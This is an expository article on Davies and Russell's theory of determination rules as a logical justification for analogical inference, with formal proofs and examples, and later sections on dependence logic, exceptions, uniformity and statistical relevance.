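# Determination rules as a logical basis for analogical inference

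## Arguments from a single similar case and what would justify them

A determination rule states that one property of a thing fixes another, without specifying how. For example, nationality determines native language, with a few exceptions, and a person can know this without knowing which language the people of a given country speak. Todd Davies and Stuart Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), proposed such rules as a logical basis for analogical inference, which means drawing a conclusion about one case from observations of a similar one.

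Analogical inference has a mixed record. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, which is structurally similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and it proved to be an effective painkiller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) cites this as a typical success. Galileo saw shadows on the moon that behaved like the shadows of mountains on Earth, and rightly concluded that the moon has mountains. But Norton (2011) points out in *Analogy* that the moon also has depressions that look like seas but contain no water, so the same comparison with Earth can also lead to the false conclusion that the moon has seas.

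Davies came to the subject through a moral argument. The philosopher Judith Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist with a kidney ailment, who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Most people think that nobody could be required to stay connected. Thomson concluded that a woman pregnant through rape may have an abortion even if the fetus has a full right to life. Davies had believed that whether abortion is permissible depended entirely on whether the fetus has that right. He agreed with Thomson about the violinist, but could not tell whether this gave him a reason to change his mind or whether he was falling for a trick. In *Analogy*, a revised version of his Stanford senior thesis, Davies (1985) therefore asked why any rational person should ever find an argument from analogy convincing.

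Before Davies, Weitzenfeld (1984), in *Valid Reasoning by Analogy*, proposed that analogical reasoning is deduction from a premise that is itself often uncertain. Russell finished his doctoral thesis in computer science at Stanford in 1986, though catalogues list it as Russell (1987), *Analogical and Inductive Reasoning*. Davies and Russell wrote a first version of their joint paper by June 1986 and presented the paper at the 1987 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Milan. The fullest statement of the theory is a book chapter, Davies (1988), *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*. Davies and Russell wanted a test that a programmer could build into a machine so that it would draw conclusions by analogy only when it should. They left it to psychologists to describe how people reason.

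### The form of the argument

The argument concerns two cases. The source, S, is the case already observed, and the target, T, is the similar case about which somebody wants to know more. P stands for the property, or set of properties, that the two share. Q is a further property of the source. The reasoner carries Q over from source to target, a step called projection:

S has P and Q.
T has P.
Therefore T has Q.

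In logic, an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. This one is not valid, as an example from Davies and Russell shows. Bob and John each own a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback. John's car is worth about $3,500, which is a good indication that Bob's is too. John's car is also red, but that is no indication that Bob's is red. Both arguments have true premises and the same S, T and P. They differ only in Q, which is a price in one and a colour in the other, yet only the argument about price makes its conclusion very probable. Its strength must therefore come from information that the premises leave out.

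Older logic textbooks partly acknowledged this. In one from 1936, quoted by Norton, Joyce sets out the same schema but adds that its value depends entirely on a causal connection between the shared property and the projected one. This is a large addition, because whether two properties are causally connected is a question of fact that the form of an argument can't settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and holds that nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for analogical inference, or even a plausible candidate.

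### Why the number of instances does not help

The argument breaks naturally into two steps. From the one observed case, S, the reasoner first infers the generalization that everything with P has Q, written ∀x (P(x) ⇒ Q(x)). The reasoner then applies it to T. Aristotle analysed arguments from example in this way. In his example, the war of the Thebans against their neighbours the Phocians was an evil, so war against neighbours is an evil, so it would be an evil for the Athenians to fight their neighbours the Thebans.

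The step from the generalization to the target is valid, so all the risk lies in the step from one case to the generalization. The problem of analogy thus seems to reduce to the problem of induction by enumeration, in which people come to believe a general statement by collecting instances of it. Davies assumes that similarities good enough to support a conclusion about one target would support it about any other target that has them, so a test for good analogies is also a test for good generalizations from one case. But he denies that the usual standards of induction supply this test.

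Davies gives the example of someone who examines one red robin and finds that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak has a scratch. It is reasonable to expect other red robins to have legs longer than their beaks, but silly to expect the next one to have a scratched beak. Yet the two conclusions do equally well on the four things that Davies says people consider when they judge an induction. Each has one confirming instance. Neither has a known counterexample, since the observer has looked closely at only one beak. A single bird offers no variety among instances. The fourth consideration, which comes from Nelson Goodman's work on induction, is whether the property is of a kind that people generalize about at all, and both the length of a beak and a scratch on it are ordinary properties that meet this condition.

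Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, describes a traveller who meets her first Italian. When she hears him speak Italian, she concludes at once that all Italians speak it, but when she learns that he is called Giuseppe, she does not conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. Each generalization would rest on the same one man, and Russell attributes the difference to what she already knew about countries, languages and names.

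An argument from two instances can even be weaker than an argument from one. In his thesis, Davies imagines an American student who crossed into East Berlin yesterday and had his passport stamped by a border guard. When the student returns to the checkpoint today, he expects from this one instance that the guard on duty will do the same, and he is very likely right. Later he boards a bus from Patras to Athens, and the first two passengers he notices are speaking Italian. He would be rash to conclude from these two instances that the next two people he sees will be Italian, since he is in Greece. If the next five or ten are also Italian, he may well start to suspect that he is on a private tour bus. The number of instances therefore matters once it is large, but it cannot explain why one stamped passport was enough to justify the student's expectation at the checkpoint.

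A defender of induction may answer that people already know something about scratches when they look at a robin. They have seen scratches before, on birds and on furniture, and know that accidents cause them. This is surely right, but it gives up the claim at issue, because the difference between the two conclusions then comes from this other knowledge and not from the number of robins.

### Why the amount of similarity does not help

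The older and more popular answer is that an analogy is as strong as the similarity between its two cases. John Stuart Mill held that each resemblance between two things makes it somewhat more probable that they share a further property, even when nobody knows of a connection between the resemblance and that property. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted this idea. Patrick Winston wrote a program that counted the attributes two cases shared and projected a further attribute from one to the other if the count was high enough.

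The robin example already counts against this. The observed bird and the next one are similar in that both are red robins, whether the question is about legs or scratches. Davies gives a similar example of new cars outside the Ford plant in Dearborn, Michigan, all of the same model, body and colour. Someone who finds a 2.3-litre engine in one car can reasonably expect one in the next, but someone who finds a wadded-up piece of paper on the back seat cannot reasonably expect another. If a program gives each pair of cases a similarity score, and support for a projection depends only on that score, then the engine and the paper must receive equal support, because the pair of cars is the same. As Davies stresses in the 1988 chapter, a better way of computing the score does not change this if the score still does not depend on the conclusion.

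Sometimes the less similar pair gives the better argument. A newcomer to Palo Alto is looking for the stadium on the day of the football game between Stanford and Berkeley. A blond woman in a gold Honda Civic turns towards the freeway. When another blond woman approaches in another gold Honda Civic, the newcomer can't infer which way she will turn. Then a man on foot in a Berkeley sweatshirt turns towards Stanford. When a car with a "Go Bears" sticker approaches, the newcomer can infer that it will probably turn the same way, even though a man and a car have far less in common than the two Hondas.

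Someone could try to rescue the theory by giving the sweatshirt and the sticker an enormous weight, but Davies replies that this weight makes sense only to a person who knows that Berkeley supporters are going to the game and that people with the same destination tend to turn at the same corners. For any other question, the sweatshirt might be irrelevant. The reply seems decisive, because a measure that changes with the question already depends on a judgment of relevance, and the measure was supposed to explain relevance.

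Mill's principle can also fail outright. Davies supposes an audience of three brown-haired people, two named Jones and one named Smith. The chance that a given member of the audience is a Jones is two in three. If someone else in the audience turns out to be a Jones, that chance falls to one in two, because one Jones and one Smith remain. On Mill's view the chance should rise, because the two people both have brown hair and came to the same event.

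Davies and Russell grant that similarity can be a successful guide when nobody has precise information about what is relevant to what, and they offer their own approach as a complement to methods that rely on it. They object that similarity does not justify the conclusion. Mill came close to the real difficulty in another chapter of *A System of Logic*, where he wrote that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and that "the only difficulty is, to find what description".

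### The two problems

If the premises are not enough to support the conclusion, the argument needs another premise. Davies and Russell look for it in background knowledge, meaning what the reasoner believed before looking at the source case, and they set two requirements for that knowledge.

**The justification problem** is to find a criterion that an analogical inference can meet only if its conclusion is sufficiently established as true. In practice, this means stating the background knowledge that, together with the premises, entails the conclusion. If the premises and the background knowledge are true, so is the conclusion. If the background knowledge is wrong, the conclusion about the target may be too, but other people can now look for the mistake in a definite statement.

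The **non-redundancy problem** is to find background knowledge that does not imply the conclusion when combined with information about the target alone. The reasoner must also need information from the source to reach the conclusion.

With K for the background knowledge, the two demands come to this:

- K, together with P(S), Q(S) and P(T), implies Q(T).
- K, together with P(T) alone, does not imply Q(T).

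The obvious candidate for K is the generalization "all P are Q", which solves the justification problem but fails the test of non-redundancy. If Bob knows that every 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback in good condition is worth about $3,500, and that his own car is one, he can validly infer that his car is worth about $3,500. He doesn't need to know anything about John's car to do so.

Even if a source does nothing to prove a true and well-supported conclusion, it can still be useful by suggesting it. The reasoner then checks the conclusion by other means, which may be quicker than searching for a proof from scratch. In his thesis, Davies thought that this view missed the point of reasoning by analogy. It implies that an analogy can't establish anything that didn't already follow from what the reasoner knew, but people turn to a similar case because they don't know enough about the target.

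The learning programs of the time also differ in which of the two demands they meet. In explanation-based generalization, a program uses its existing theory to prove why an example turned out as it did, and keeps the result as a general rule. Its conclusions are justified, but the example adds no information. Programs that rely on similarity learn something new from the example but have no justification for projecting it to other cases. Davies aimed for inference that meets both demands.

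The 1988 version of the story, in which the other owner is called Sue, shows that something can fill this gap. Sue tells Bob that a dealer has offered her $3,500 for her car as a trade-in. Before they spoke, Bob did not know what his own car was worth and had no way to calculate it, so her news was not redundant. But he was already fairly sure that he could get about as much for his car as a dealer would give for hers. This expectation was weaker than "all P are Q" because it named no price, but it was strong enough for him to infer his car's approximate value from her offer. Bob had a determination rule: a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its trade-in value.

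## The determination rule and why it makes the inference valid

To use his determination rule as a premise, Bob needs a sentence of logic that relates the value of his car to the value of Sue's without specifying either value. Davies and Russell give one form for yes-or-no questions, another for questions with many possible answers, and a general definition that covers both.

### Decision rules

A decision rule applies when the outcome is something that a case either has or lacks:

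(∀x (P(x) ⇒ Q(x))) ∨ (∀x (P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(x)))

Here ∀x means "for every x", ⇒ means "if … then", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", so the formula means that either everything that is P is also Q, or nothing that is P is Q. Davies gives the example of cars leaving San Francisco on the Golden Gate Bridge. A driver may be sure that either all of them have to pay a toll or none do, but not know which. If she hears of one car that had to pay, she can rule out "none" and conclude that she will have to pay too.

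In his thesis, Davies admits that he has no idea whether Turkish people need visas to go to Greece, but he has a feeling that either they all do or none of them do. One Turk who has been to Greece could therefore settle the question for him. Davies credits Stan Rosenschein with an equivalent formula, which makes the comparison between two cases explicit:

∀x, y ((P(x) ∧ P(y)) ⇒ (Q(x) ⇔ Q(y)))

If x and y are both P, then x is Q exactly when y is Q.

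### Functional dependencies

Russell applies a decision rule to traffic in Japan, where every car must keep to the same side of the road, whether that is the left or the right. The same goes for cars in Kenya and in France, and it would be tedious to write a separate decision rule for each country. A functional dependency covers them all:

∀x, y (F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y))

F and G are functions, which assign a value to each thing. If F(x) is the country that car x is in and G(x) is the side of the road it drives on, the formula means that any two cars in the same country drive on the same side. It doesn't specify which side.

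F can also stand for several functions, as in Bob's rule, where six features of a car together determine its value. Davies and Russell took this form from database theory, where designers use functional dependencies to keep data consistent. If two records have the same employee number but different dates of birth, at least one of them contains a mistake. In an argument by analogy, the same kind of rule is used to infer a missing value.

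### The general definition

Some rules mix yes-or-no properties with others. For example, a student athlete's school, year and sport, and whether the athlete is female, determine who the coach is and whether the athlete has to do sit-ups. Predicate logic, the standard language for statements about things and their properties, cannot refer to a statement's truth value. Davies and Russell therefore add a polar variable, i, which goes in front of a statement and means "whether or not", so i Female(x) means "whether or not x is female". The value of i is either affirmation, which leaves the statement as it is, or negation, which puts "not" in front.

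Whether a determination holds can depend on whether the determinant has a polar variable. Every ambulance has a siren, so being an ambulance determines whether a vehicle has one. But *whether or not* a vehicle is an ambulance does not determine whether it has a siren, because some other vehicles, such as fire engines, have sirens and others, such as milk vans, don't.

The general definition concerns statements with blanks in them, such as "x has nationality n" and "x has native language l". Σ (sigma) stands for the determinant and X (a Greek chi) for the outcome:

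Σ[x, y] ≻ X[x, z] if and only if ∀y, z ((∃x (Σ[x, y] ∧ X[x, z])) ⇒ ∀x (Σ[x, y] ⇒ X[x, z]))

The sign ≻ means "determines" and ∃x means "there is at least one x". The variable x stands for the case and appears on both sides. The variable y stands for whatever appears only in the determinant, such as the nationality, and z for whatever appears only in the outcome, such as the language. The formula means that, for any values of y and z, if at least one case has both y and z, then every case that has y has z.

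Both simpler forms follow from this definition. Suppose the determinant is P(x) and the outcome is i Q(x). When i is affirmation, the definition means that if one P is Q, all Ps are Q. When i is negation, it means that if one P is not Q, no P is Q. Together these amount to the decision rule. If the determinant is F(x) = y and the outcome is G(x) = z, the definition gives the functional dependency.

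In 1986 Russell described determination as a new logical connective, like "and" or "if … then", but by the following year he and Davies had concluded that it could not be one. A connective joins complete sentences, such as "Jack is British" and "Jack speaks English", each of which is true or false. Determination needs sentences that still have blanks, because it is about how the contents of those blanks vary together.

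### The proof

Suppose that nationality determines native language, that Jill is British and that her native language is English. Jack is British too. With N(x, n) for "x has nationality n" and L(x, l) for "x has native language l", the proof that Jack's native language is English runs as follows:

1. ∀n, l ((∃x (N(x, n) ∧ L(x, l))) ⇒ ∀x (N(x, n) ⇒ L(x, l))). This is the determination rule.
2. N(Jill, UK) ∧ L(Jill, English). This is what the reasoner knows about the source.
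3. N(Jack, UK). This is what the reasoner knows about the target.
4. ∃x (N(x, UK) ∧ L(x, English)). This follows from line 2, because Jill is such a person.
5. (∃x (N(x, UK) ∧ L(x, English))) ⇒ ∀x (N(x, UK) ⇒ L(x, English)). This is line 1 with the UK for n and English for l.
6. ∀x (N(x, UK) ⇒ L(x, English)). This follows from lines 4 and 5.
7. N(Jack, UK) ⇒ L(Jack, English). This is line 6 with Jack for x.
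8. L(Jack, English). This follows from lines 3 and 7.

The proof solves the justification problem, since line 8 must be true if lines 1 to 3 are. It also solves the non-redundancy problem, because the rule (line 1) and Jack's nationality (line 3) don't prove that he speaks English without the information about Jill in line 2. In a world where all British people speak only Welsh and every other nation has a single language of its own, lines 1 and 3 are true but line 8 is false.

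Line 6 is the generalization that all British people speak English. In the ordinary argument from analogy, the uncertain step was the one from a single case to a generalization. Here that step is valid, and the uncertainty is in line 1 instead. The reasoner can also keep line 6 and apply it to other British people without consulting Jill again. As Russell points out, one Italian is likewise enough to show that all Italians speak Italian. A program that used explanation-based generalization would first need a theory that derives Italian vocabulary and grammar from facts about Italy, and nobody has such a theory.

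But not every determination rule meets the demand for non-redundancy. Davies proves in his thesis that if all P are Q, then P determines Q, so every ordinary generalization counts as a determination rule. Someone who believes that nationality determines language only because she has a complete list of nations and their languages learns nothing from Jill's case. Non-redundancy therefore depends on what the reasoner knows besides the rule. She must know that British people share a language without yet knowing which one.

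### How a program uses the rule

Davies and Russell describe how to add this form of inference to MRS, a logic programming system. In their example, somebody asks the program for Jack's native language, and its database contains these facts:

| Person | Nationality | Sex | Height | Native language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | UK | Male | 6′ | (not recorded) |
| Giuseppe | Italy | Male | 6′ | Italian |
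| Jill | UK | Female | 5′10″ | English |

The program proceeds in five steps:

1. It looks for a determination rule whose outcome is native language, and finds that nationality determines it.
2. It looks up Jack's nationality, which is the UK.
3. It looks for somebody else with that nationality, and finds Jill.
4. It looks up Jill's native language, which is English.
5. It returns English as the answer for Jack.

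A program that counted shared attributes would have chosen Giuseppe, who has the same sex and height as Jack, and would have concluded that Jack speaks Italian. The program that uses determination rules never compares heights, because no rule connects height with language. It can also infer similarities that the database doesn't list. If the database gave Jill's birthplace as London but left out her nationality, the program could still use her as the source, provided it had a rule relating birthplace to nationality.

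Starting from the rule also saves work, because programs that look for the most similar case have to match the target against every possible source in every possible way. Davies and Russell also compare their method with ordinary rules, using a database of the resale values of 7,500 car models. If each model has its own rule, such as "a 1973 Dodge van is worth $650", a program that tries the rules one after another needs about 3,750 attempts on average to find the right one. It needs four steps if it instead uses the single rule that model determines value, together with one typical car of each model.

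This comparison makes determination rules look somewhat better than they are. The four steps don't include any search through the 7,500 typical cars, so they assume that the program can go straight to a car of the right model. The older method would also be fast if the program could go straight to the right rule. Davies acknowledges in the 1988 chapter that determination rules may be impractical with a large library of cases unless the program has further guidance on where to look. A more secure advantage is that the programmer only has to know what the prices depend on, because the program can pick up the prices themselves from cases as they come in.

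### The laws of functional dependency

Some determination rules follow from others. According to *Locally Consistent K-relations* (2025), Armstrong showed in 1974 that three laws are enough to derive every functional dependency that follows from a given set. A, B and C stand for sets of properties:

- **Reflexivity:** A determines B whenever B is part of A. For example, nationality and age together determine age.
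- **Augmentation:** If A determines B, then A and C together determine B and C together.
- **Transitivity:** If A determines B and B determines C, then A determines C.

A short derivation in *Functional Dependence in Strategic Games* (2013) shows that if A determines C, then A and B together also determine C. In Davies's example, a US zip code determines a state. By reflexivity, a person's zip code and the niceness of the neighbours together determine the zip code. By transitivity, they therefore determine the state, even though the neighbours' niceness is irrelevant. Adding facts to the determinant of a true rule leaves it true, a property logicians call monotonicity.

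Grädel and Väänänen (2013), in *Dependence and Independence*, retell Armstrong's proof that the laws are complete. The proof shows that two imaginary cases are always enough to refute a rule that doesn't follow from the laws. Someone who knows that nationality determines language, for example, might wonder whether language must then determine nationality. She lists everything that language determines according to the laws, which here is only language itself, and imagines two people who agree on everything in the list and on nothing else. A Briton and an American who both grew up speaking English are such a pair. They satisfy the rule that nationality determines language but violate its converse, so the converse does not follow.

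### Dependence logic

In 2007 Jouko Väänänen added formulas for dependence to the language of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dependence Logic* (2017) explains his system with candidates for a job, each of whom has a nationality, a score and a result. The formula =(score, result) means that any two candidates with the same score get the same result. A formula in dependence logic is true or false for a set of assignments of values, called a team, rather than for one assignment at a time as in ordinary logic. One candidate's nationality, score and result make up one assignment.

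As Grädel and Väänänen note, a team with only one member satisfies every dependence formula, because it contains no two members that could disagree. Giuseppe alone satisfies both "nationality determines language" and "nationality determines first name". The source case therefore cannot test the rule, and support for the rule has to come from somewhere else. A dependence that holds in a team also holds in every smaller team within it, but it may fail in a larger one. Nationality may determine language among everyone a traveller has met so far, but not once the next person is included.

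In *A Simple Logic of Functional Dependence*, Baltag and van Benthem (2021) distinguish global from local dependence, using a table of the six restaurants in a small town. Price does not determine food in general, since one moderately priced restaurant is Italian and another is Indonesian. But both expensive restaurants are Dutch, so price locally determines food at an expensive restaurant. A global dependence is one that holds locally in every row of the table.

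The inference about Jack needs only a local dependence. The proof applies the determination rule only to the UK, so it would still work if the reasoner knew that all British people share a native language but didn't know whether the same is true of the Swiss. The dependence also serves a different purpose here than in the restaurant table. The table describes the town completely, so anyone can check a dependence by reading down the columns. Someone who reasons by analogy has seen perhaps one row and uses the dependence to fill in another.

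### Implication, causation, correlation and supervenience

"All British people speak English" is an **implication**. It specifies the language, while the determination rule only relates one person's language to another's. The two ideas are still close, since *From IF to BI* (2011) expresses dependence as an implication between two statements about constancy: if nationality is constant across a group of people, then so is their language.

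Determination is not causation either. A zip code determines a state, but it does not cause the town to be where it is. Davies and Russell list both "disease determines symptoms" and "symptoms determine disease" as examples, although only the disease is a cause. They remark that the second works less well. Nor does nationality directly cause native language, since someone who becomes British at forty does not acquire a new native language. Where people grow up largely accounts for both.

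The inference does not require the causal connection that Joyce's textbook demanded, because no step of the proof involves causes. Davies thinks that everyday determination statements, such as "what school you attend determines what courses are available", reflect a causal theory. This is plausible, and knowledge of causes may often be why people believe a determination rule.

Two variables can be strongly correlated without one determining the other. Taller people tend to weigh more, but two people of the same height often differ in weight. One variable can also determine another without being correlated with it in the usual sense. Each of the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 determines its square, yet the correlation coefficient between the numbers and their squares is zero, because the squares fall as the numbers approach zero from below and rise by the same amounts above it. Correlation is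 also symmetric, while determination often runs only one way. A zip code determines a state, but a state contains many zip codes.

The closest philosophical concept to a determination rule is **supervenience**. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one set of properties supervenes on another if exact similarity in the second guarantees exact similarity in the first. For example, many philosophers hold that two people could not differ mentally without differing physically. Supervenience has nearly the same form as a functional dependency, and Humberstone's *Supervenience, Dependence, Disjunction* (2019) explores the connections between the two. But supervenience involves necessity. Even the weak version, defined in the appendix to the encyclopedia's entry, covers any two individuals in any possible world, whereas a determination rule covers only the actual world.

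This doesn't affect whether the inference is valid, because Jack and Jill both live in the actual world, but it can greatly affect whether anyone has grounds to believe the rule. If people of the same nationality in a room all happen to be the same height, then nationality determines height in that room. An inference about somebody in the room would be valid and its conclusion true, but nobody would have a reason to accept the rule before measuring everyone.

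The word "determines" can mislead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* uses it much as Davies and Russell do, to mean that sameness in one respect brings sameness in another. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that philosophers widely take determination to be asymmetric and hold that nothing determines itself. In Davies and Russell's sense, everything determines itself, by the law of reflexivity. Their term describes a pattern in the facts without explaining why the pattern exists.

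### Exceptions and trivial rules

Switzerland is the standard counterexample to the rule that nationality determines native language. Given one Swiss person who grew up speaking German, the rule implies that all Swiss people did, and given one who grew up speaking French, it implies that they all grew up speaking French. If the reasoner also believes that each person has only one native language, these conclusions contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A rule with even one exception is false as a premise in a proof, though it may be nearly true for everyday purposes.

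In their program, Davies and Russell exclude the Swiss from the rule. Davies later adds India and Canada as exceptions, and people with two nationalities also pose a problem. Excluding exceptions keeps the rule true only if the list is complete, and a traveller who meets her first citizen of an unfamiliar country can't tell whether that country belongs on the list. For this reason Davies also developed a statistical version of the rule, which measures how often it holds.

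Other rules are true for trivial reasons. Davies gives the example that the colour of Smirdley's shirt determines how many steps the Statue of Liberty has. The number of steps never changes, so it is the same on any two days when the shirt is the same colour. Baltag and van Benthem treat a constant as depending on the empty set of variables and therefore, by monotonicity, on every set of variables.

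A constant outcome is both determined by a variable and independent of it, which conflicts with how people ordinarily talk about dependence. In Galileo's experiment at the Leaning Tower of Pisa, balls of the same size but different mass took the same time to fall. Grädel and Väänänen conclude, as Galileo did, that the time is independent of the mass. But the mass also determines the time in these trials, since any two balls of equal mass fell in equal times.

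Davies's 1985 thesis contains a theorem, which he credits to Jerry Hobbs, that if whether a thing is P determines whether it is Q, then whether it is Q also determines whether it is P. The theorem is false. Suppose every car is fuel-efficient but only some are American. Whether a car is American then determines whether it is fuel-efficient, because the answer is always yes, but its fuel efficiency does not determine whether it is American. In the 1988 chapter, Davies treats determination as a relation that isn't symmetric.

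A determination rule with a constant outcome never leads to a false conclusion. Someone who counts the steps on a day when Smirdley wears blue can validly infer the number for the next blue day. The only drawback is that she might wait for a blue shirt when any day would do. The rule therefore guarantees that the determinant is enough to fix the outcome, but not that any part of the determinant is needed.

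A determinant can also be so fine that no two cases share a value of it. If every passport has a different number and every person has one passport, then passport number determines native language, height, favourite food and everything else about a person. This rule has no exceptions, even in Switzerland, but it is useless because a program using it would get stuck at the third step, since nobody else has Jack's passport number.

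### Coarse and fine determinants

Many rules fall between the one that uses nationality and the one that uses passport number. In Switzerland, for instance, we could add a person's canton to the determinant. This helps with Geneva, where the local language is French, and Zurich, where it is German, but the canton of Fribourg has large communities of both. Adding the village would remove some of the remaining exceptions, and adding the household would remove more. Any of these additions may make a false rule true, and by monotonicity none can make a true rule false.

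But adding a property can also reduce the number of sources, and can never increase it. Suppose a reasoner has 1,000 past cases and a determinant made up of yes-or-no properties, each of which independently divides the cases in half. With one property, about 500 past cases match the target. With five, about 31 do, and with ten, only about one. A finer rule is more likely to be true but less likely to have a source, so a useful determination rule has to be fine enough to be true and coarse enough that at least one past case matches the target.

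An example from the thesis shows how this choice can matter. Pierre, a Frenchman, needed a visa when he came to the United States as a research associate at Stanford. His friend François is about to come from France to study at Berkeley. Davies supposes that a traveller's nationality and destination determine whether he needs a visa, so François can conclude that he needs one too. The two men are going to different universities and only one of them is a student, but these differences don't affect the conclusion because the determinant includes neither university nor student status.

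In 1989, however, the United States began to admit French tourists without a visa for short visits, while French students still needed one. This made Davies's rule false, and a French tourist would have been a misleading source for François. The obvious repair is to add the purpose of the visit to the determinant. But then Pierre no longer matches François, because Pierre came to do research and François is coming to study. François has to find a French student who has already made the trip.

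Davies and Russell found the same difficulty in planning and design, where a program tries to reuse its solution to an old problem. They assumed that an exact specification of a problem determines its solution, but a new problem rarely has the same specification as an old one. They thought the key issue was finding more abstract descriptions of problems and solutions, so that less specific rules could apply without an exact match, but they left this issue unresolved.

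## Uniformity and relevance when the rule has exceptions

A single exception makes a strict rule false, so "nationality determines native language" and "nationality determines height" are both false. But knowing one Briton's native language gives you good reason to expect another Briton to share it, while knowing one Briton's height gives you little reason to expect another to be just as tall. To tell such rules apart, Davies needed a measure of how often a rule holds.

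Adding factors to the determinant until the exceptions disappear doesn't help when the outcome is complicated. A court's verdict, for instance, depends on the facts, the law, the lawyers, the judge and perhaps the jury. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley wrote a program that compares legal cases along a set of dimensions, but Davies calls these dimensions determinants of the verdict only "in a loose sense". Two cases may agree on every dimension and still end differently. A description detailed enough to rule this out would probably be useless for analogy, because it would fit only one trial.

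Davies concludes that nobody can specify strict rules for outcomes like this, even though people can often name what an outcome depends on. One alternative is to treat the rule as a default and follow it unless there is a reason not to in the case at hand. Davies develops another alternative, replacing the rule with a probability.

### Uniformity

The obvious candidate is a conditional probability:

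Pr(G(x) = G(y) | F(x) = F(y))

Pr means "the probability that" and the vertical bar means "given that". If F is nationality and G is native language, this is the probability that two different people picked at random have the same native language, given that they have the same nationality. If the strict rule is true, the probability is 1.

Davies thinks this is often the wrong probability for reasoning about something new. He imagines someone on a desert island who sees a green bird of an unfamiliar species, the shreeble, and wants to know how likely the next shreeble is to be green too. She already knows ten other species. In each of nine of them, nearly all the birds are the same colour. The tenth, the variabird, comes in many colours, and she has seen far more variabirds than birds of any other species.

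Davies gives no figures, so the following numbers are invented. In each of the nine uniform species, two birds match in colour 95% of the time, while two variabirds match only 20% of the time. The observer has seen 100 birds of each uniform species and 900 variabirds. Variabirds are therefore half of all the birds she has seen, but they make up about 90% of the pairs in which both birds belong to the same species. This is because 900 birds form more than 400,000 different pairs, while 100 birds form only 4,950. The chance that a random same-species pair matches in colour is therefore:

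0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.275

If she instead works out the chance for each species and then takes the average over the ten species, she gets:

(9 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.20) / 10 = 0.875

There is also a third way to pick the birds, and each way answers a different question:

| How to pick the two birds | Chance that they match in colour |
|---|---|
| Pick a pair from all the same-species pairs | 0.275 |
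| Pick a bird, then another bird of its species | 0.575 |
| Pick a species, then two birds of that species | 0.875 |

The observer is asking about a species she has never seen before, so the answer depends on how often a species is uniform in colour, not on how many variabirds there are. Nine of the ten species she knows are uniform, and the answer is therefore 0.875. If she wanted to bet on whether two birds of the same species, picked from all the pairs she has seen, have the same colour, she should use 0.275.

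Davies's formula for uniformity follows this reasoning:

U(G | F) = (1/p) Σ wᵢ Pr(G(x) = G(y) | F(x) = F(y) = Pᵢ)

Here p is the number of groups, such as species, Pᵢ is the i-th group, and wᵢ is its weight. Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the simple average, as in the calculation that came to 0.875. Russell had already defined this special case in his thesis, calling it "partial determination", and he also suggested the word "uniformity" to Davies.

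The weights are meant to account for the reasoner knowing some groups better than others. A species of which she has seen 200 birds should count for more than one of which she has seen two, but Davies doesn't specify how much more. The weights have to average 1, since otherwise U could be greater than 1 and would not be a probability. They also can't be proportional to the number of pairs, because the variabirds would dominate again and the result would go back to 0.275. A sensible weight would rise with sample size, then level off once the sample is large enough to be reliable.

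The figure of 0.875 also depends on treating the new species as a random draw from the known ones. But birds on a remote island may vary more in colour than birds elsewhere, or less. A visitor is also more likely to meet a common species than a rare one, and the only very common species she knows is the variable one. If common species tend to be variable, the first bird she meets has more than a one in ten chance of belonging to a variable species. Ten species may also be too few to show how species vary in general.

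Even if the assumption holds, 0.875 is an average that fits none of the ten species. The shreeble is probably either quite uniform or quite variable, and a second bird helps to show which. Before the observer sees it, the chance that shreebles vary as much as variabirds is 10%. If the second shreeble is a different colour from the first, this chance rises to 64%, because 0.08 of the 0.125 total probability of a mismatch comes from the possibility that the species is variable.

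Uniformity also depends on how people divide things into groups. If ornithologists split the variabirds into five subspecies, each as varied in colour as the whole species, there are 14 groups instead of ten, and the average falls from 0.875 to about 0.68, although the birds' colours are unchanged. When uniformity is below 1, a superfluous distinction can lower the average, as it does here, or raise it. Davies writes that superfluous facts do no harm to uniformity, just as they do no harm to a strict rule, but this is guaranteed only when the uniformity is exactly 1, because every part of a perfectly uniform group is also perfectly uniform.

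Davies applies this to nationality and native language. Despite exceptions such as Switzerland, most countries that people know are uniform, so when they meet somebody from an unfamiliar country, they can expect that a randomly chosen compatriot probably speaks the same language. When they meet a Swiss person, they should use the probability for Switzerland alone instead of the average over countries, because they already know that Switzerland is mixed.

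### Relevance

Uniformity can be high even if the determinant has nothing to do with the outcome. The number of steps in the Statue of Liberty, for example, is constant, so its uniformity given the colour of Smirdley's shirt is 1.

The same thing can happen when the outcome varies. Suppose that 90% of the people in every country are right-handed and the rest are left-handed. Two people from the same country are both right-handed with probability 0.81 and both left-handed with probability 0.01, so the uniformity of handedness given nationality is 0.82. Two people from different countries also match 82% of the time, so the high uniformity does not show that nationality is relevant to handedness.

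Davies therefore defines the statistical relevance of F to G by comparing the uniformity with the chance of a match when F is unknown:

R(F, G) = |U(G | F) − Pr(G(x) = G(y))|

The vertical bars mean that a negative difference counts as positive. R is 1 − 1 = 0 for the shirt and 0.82 − 0.82 = 0 for nationality and handedness.

Because R ignores the sign of the difference, it can be high even when an analogy would be a bad idea. In a long line of cars, each with one driver and one passenger, two people picked from the whole line have the same role about half the time, but two people from the same car never do. The car a person is in is therefore quite relevant to that person's role, with an R of about 0.5. But if one person in a car is the driver, the other is not. Anyone projecting a property from one case to another therefore has to check U as well as R.

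Davies also gives a logical definition of relevance for strict rules. F is relevant to G if some set of properties that includes F determines G, but no longer does so when F is removed. For example, a person's zip code and the niceness of the neighbours together determine the state, but only the zip code is needed, so it is relevant.

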